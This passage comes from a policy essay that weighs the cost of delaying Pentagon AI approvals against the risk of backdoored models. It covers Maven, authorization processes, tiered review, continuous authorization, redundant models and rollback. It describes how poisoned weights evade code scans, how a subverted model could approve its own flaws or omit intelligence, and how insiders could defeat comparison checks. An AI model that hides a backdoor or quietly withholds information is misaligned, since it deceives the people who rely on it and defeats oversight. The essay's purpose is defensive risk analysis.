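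This is a large saving even if the figure is only roughly right. But the figure compares exercises with a real war, and besides adding AI, Maven brought satellite data to the Army's targeting staff and replaced a manual approval process with a digital one. Some of the saving would have come from ordinary software, with no risk of a backdoored model.

The claims from the 2026 campaign against Iran are bigger and harder to check. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike ten times as many targets on the first day as had been possible before. CSIS also cites an unnamed official's claim that language models make targeting another five times faster. Both figures measure speed or output, not how many targets were correct or whether the strikes shortened the war. In tests that Toh and Ayoub cite, soldiers recognised tanks better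 than Maven's image tools did.

For office work, the Pentagon has published user numbers but no measure of benefit. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* says the department expects ChatGPT to free staff for higher-priority work, but someone who opens it once counts as a user even if it saves no time. MeriTalk reports that Robert Keisler, a Navy AI manager, complained that "we do AI for AI's sake" and wanted officials to define measures of effectiveness before approving a use. Those measures would let officials quantify *V*.

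Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known software problems were waiting for an ATO. This is the most serious reported harm from delay, but it is one person's account and concerns repairs to existing software, so it supports a fast route for urgent fixes more than quick fielding of new models. Delay can also weaken security. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that long approvals hold back more secure cloud designs from government networks.

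There is less evidence for the other quantities. *p* is a guess because there is no confirmed case of a backdoor in a military model. Researchers have measured *s* for backdoors they planted themselves, but not for a Pentagon review. *L* is also a guess, though a war game in which organisers secretly made a model fail could narrow it down. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether to field a particular model.

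### Matching the review to the tool

Courtney proposes three levels of review. Low-risk office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. After one service certified a mission-support tool, such as an intelligence aid, the other services would have 15 days to check that it suited their own systems. Targeting tools and autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case, with no fixed time limit.

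The table applies these levels to three tools. The losses are invented, and the full assurance case is assumed to take three months. Each tool has a monthly value of 1 and a 0.5% chance of tampering.

| Tool | Loss (*L*) | Most that review could save (*p* × *L*) | Delay | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 50 | 0.25 | 72 hours | 40% |
| Intelligence summariser | 300 | 1.5 | 15 days | 33% |
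| Targeting aid | 2,000 | 10 | Three months | 30% |

A three-month review of the office assistant would lose 3 and could save at most 0.25, so on these figures it would never be worthwhile. Even the 72-hour check may not be worth doing just to find backdoors, because an automated scan is unlikely to catch as many as 40% of them. The check may still be worthwhile for the ordinary software flaws it finds.

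The assistant's low rating is based on the assumption that its mistakes won't affect anything outside the office. ExecutiveGov says military logisticians might use ChatGPT to reconcile supply updates and draft transport requirements. A tampered assistant that understated fuel needs across an army could stop more vehicles than a faulty recogniser. An attacker might therefore choose a lightly reviewed tool whose output feeds into something more important. Officials can counter this by rating each use according to where its output goes and reviewing it again when that changes.

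An intelligence summariser could do harm by leaving things out. Analysts can guard against this by reading some of the original reports. If a subverted model omits an enemy brigade from 1% of its summaries, an analyst who checks 100 random summaries against the original reports has about a 63% chance of finding at least one omission. It is unclear which of Courtney's levels applies to this tool, because he puts document summarisation in the lowest level and intelligence analysis in the middle one. A programme manager in a hurry would have a reason to call the tool a document summariser, since that would put it in the lowest level.

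The targeting aid deserves the longest review because its mistakes can kill people before anyone notices a pattern. Requiring a human to approve every target allows wrong ones to be rejected, but it doesn't help when the model never shows a real one. The tools overlap in practice. CSIS describes language models in Maven that answer questions about documents and others that look for patterns in thousands of detected objects. If the same model does both jobs, it needs the stricter review.

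### Reusing another office's approval

Reciprocity can save months, but GAO found in 2023 that the Pentagon had only partly put a reciprocity process in place (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025, *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*). Carroll says reciprocity has had limited success because offices ask for different controls and documents, they often can't find or open each other's files, and officials gain little from relying on someone else's work. Programmes frequently give up on reciprocity and start again.

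The formula suggests that repeating a review often isn't worth the delay. If two offices each find 40% of tampering and their methods are completely independent, together they would find 64%. In the original example, the second review prevents an additional loss of only 1.2, but adds a loss of 3 if it takes another three months. The benefit is even smaller if both offices run the same tests.

Carroll recommends that a valid ATO from any office allow fielding across a service, except for systems such as nuclear command. AI red teams would continuously attack the other systems to test them. Reusing an approval is least reliable against a backdoor whose trigger exists only in the second user's setting. For example, an Air Force test of a coding model won't set off a trigger based on the name of an Army project. The Army could accept the Air Force's findings about the supplier and the model file,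 then spend a few days testing the model on Army folders and documents.

### Continuous authorization

An authorization to operate (ATO) normally lasts up to three years unless the system or the threats to it change significantly. That suits software that changes slowly. Carroll says the rules don't define a significant change precisely, so when an update arrives, managers may have to choose between installing it without another review and holding it for months. New weights can change everything a model does, so they should count as a significant change.

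Under continuous authorization, officials approve the process that produces updates instead of examining every version. The Air Force's software unit Kessel Run began working this way in 2018. The Department of Defense (2022) later required programmes to show that they continuously monitor their security controls and can respond to cyber threats in real time. They must also use an approved form of DevSecOps, which combines software development, security and operations.

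The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* sets out how continuous authorization works. A programme must already have an authority to operate (ATO) with no serious unresolved findings. Assessors examine its software platform, procedures and staff skills. Outside testers must try to break in within 90 days and then every year. Once officials approve the process, the programme can release updates without a new ATO for each one. Automated alarms warn security staff of anything unusual, and a serious alarm can lead to a review. The department's chief information security officer can then revoke the continuous authorization, although the system may return to its original ATO if the previous authorizing official agrees.

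This shortens the wait for updates but not for the first approval. It could also catch an outsider who breaks into the platform or a contractor who adds an unapproved program. It offers much less protection against an engineer who poisons training data through the approved process. The data may arrive from the right account and pass every software scan, and the backdoored model then reaches users faster than under the old system. A programme could reduce this risk by requiring separate approval for new weights, with tests for unexpected changes in behaviour, while letting routine software fixes through automatically.

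The Army is also automating evidence for first approvals through Project Gatekeeper. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the system went live on 23 October 2026 and that the Army plans to add AI models to the security testing soon. MeriTalk's *Army's Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval* explains that vendors will use these models to examine their code and produce documents for an ATO, while officials still decide whether to accept the risk. This should reduce paperwork, but a scan of the code around a model won't reveal a backdoor in its weights. If a vendor uses one subverted model both to write code and to check it, the model may also approve flaws it introduced. The Army could require that the check use a model from a different developer.

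### Limited first use

An army can start using a model for low-risk work while reviewers keep examining it for riskier tasks. Suppose 60% of a model's value comes from uses where a backdoor would do little harm. If the army allows those uses at once, the loss from a three-month review falls from 3 to 1.2. Even the 40% review is then worthwhile, because its benefit of 2 exceeds the loss.

The 18th Airborne Corps introduced Maven in stages, from simple simulations to live-fire exercises. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Soldiers wouldn't notice a dormant backdoor this way, so an army should keep its remaining checks even after a successful trial. Commanders also need to stop people from quietly using the model for tasks that reviewers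 haven't approved.

### A second independent model

A second model lowers the chance that one backdoor will hide a target. Suppose two recognisers each miss 5% of vehicles, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 vehicles, they will disagree on about 95, which people can check, and both will miss only two or three. If an enemy trigger made only one of them miss vehicles, the sudden rise in disagreements would be a warning.

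The protection disappears if both models learned from the same poisoned pictures, so a buyer should ask where each model's data came from. An attacker can also defeat it by altering the camera feed before it reaches the models, and an insider can do so by changing the program that compares their answers.

Keeping a second model ready also takes work. According to CSIS, Emil Michael said that the Pentagon couldn't easily turn on other models in its classified systems because it had relied on one vendor. Palantir says its software can work with many different models, but those models still have to be on the classified network, and users need to have tried them on the same tasks.

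### Tested rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model when the current one fails. Besides permitting the switch, an army has to store the earlier version with its settings, keep it compatible with current data and rehearse the change, so that people can still run it. A unit could test this by switching versions on an unannounced day and timing how long it takes to resume work.

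Rollback can reduce *L*, though it doesn't make tampering less likely. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 in the original example comes from the first day of failure and 600 from the weeks that follow. If the army can return to a clean version within a day, *L* falls to about 400. A review that is 80% effective then prevents an average loss of only 1.6, which no longer justifies a three-month wait. An army that can recover quickly has less need to delay an office assistant or a summariser, although analysts would still have to recheck old summaries.

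The result is different for a targeting aid. If 900 of the 1,000 in losses comes in the first few hours, a one-day rollback leaves *L* at about 900. The same review then prevents a loss of 3.6 and is still worth the wait. Rollback also can't recover secrets that a subverted agent has already sent to an enemy, and it fails if the older version was trained on the same poisoned data.

An army with a tampered model could fall back on people, but only if it still has enough of them. Twenty staff who need Maven to do the work of 2,000 can't quickly return to the old method. As armed forces cut staff to save money, a tampered model does more damage, and checking it before use becomes more valuable.
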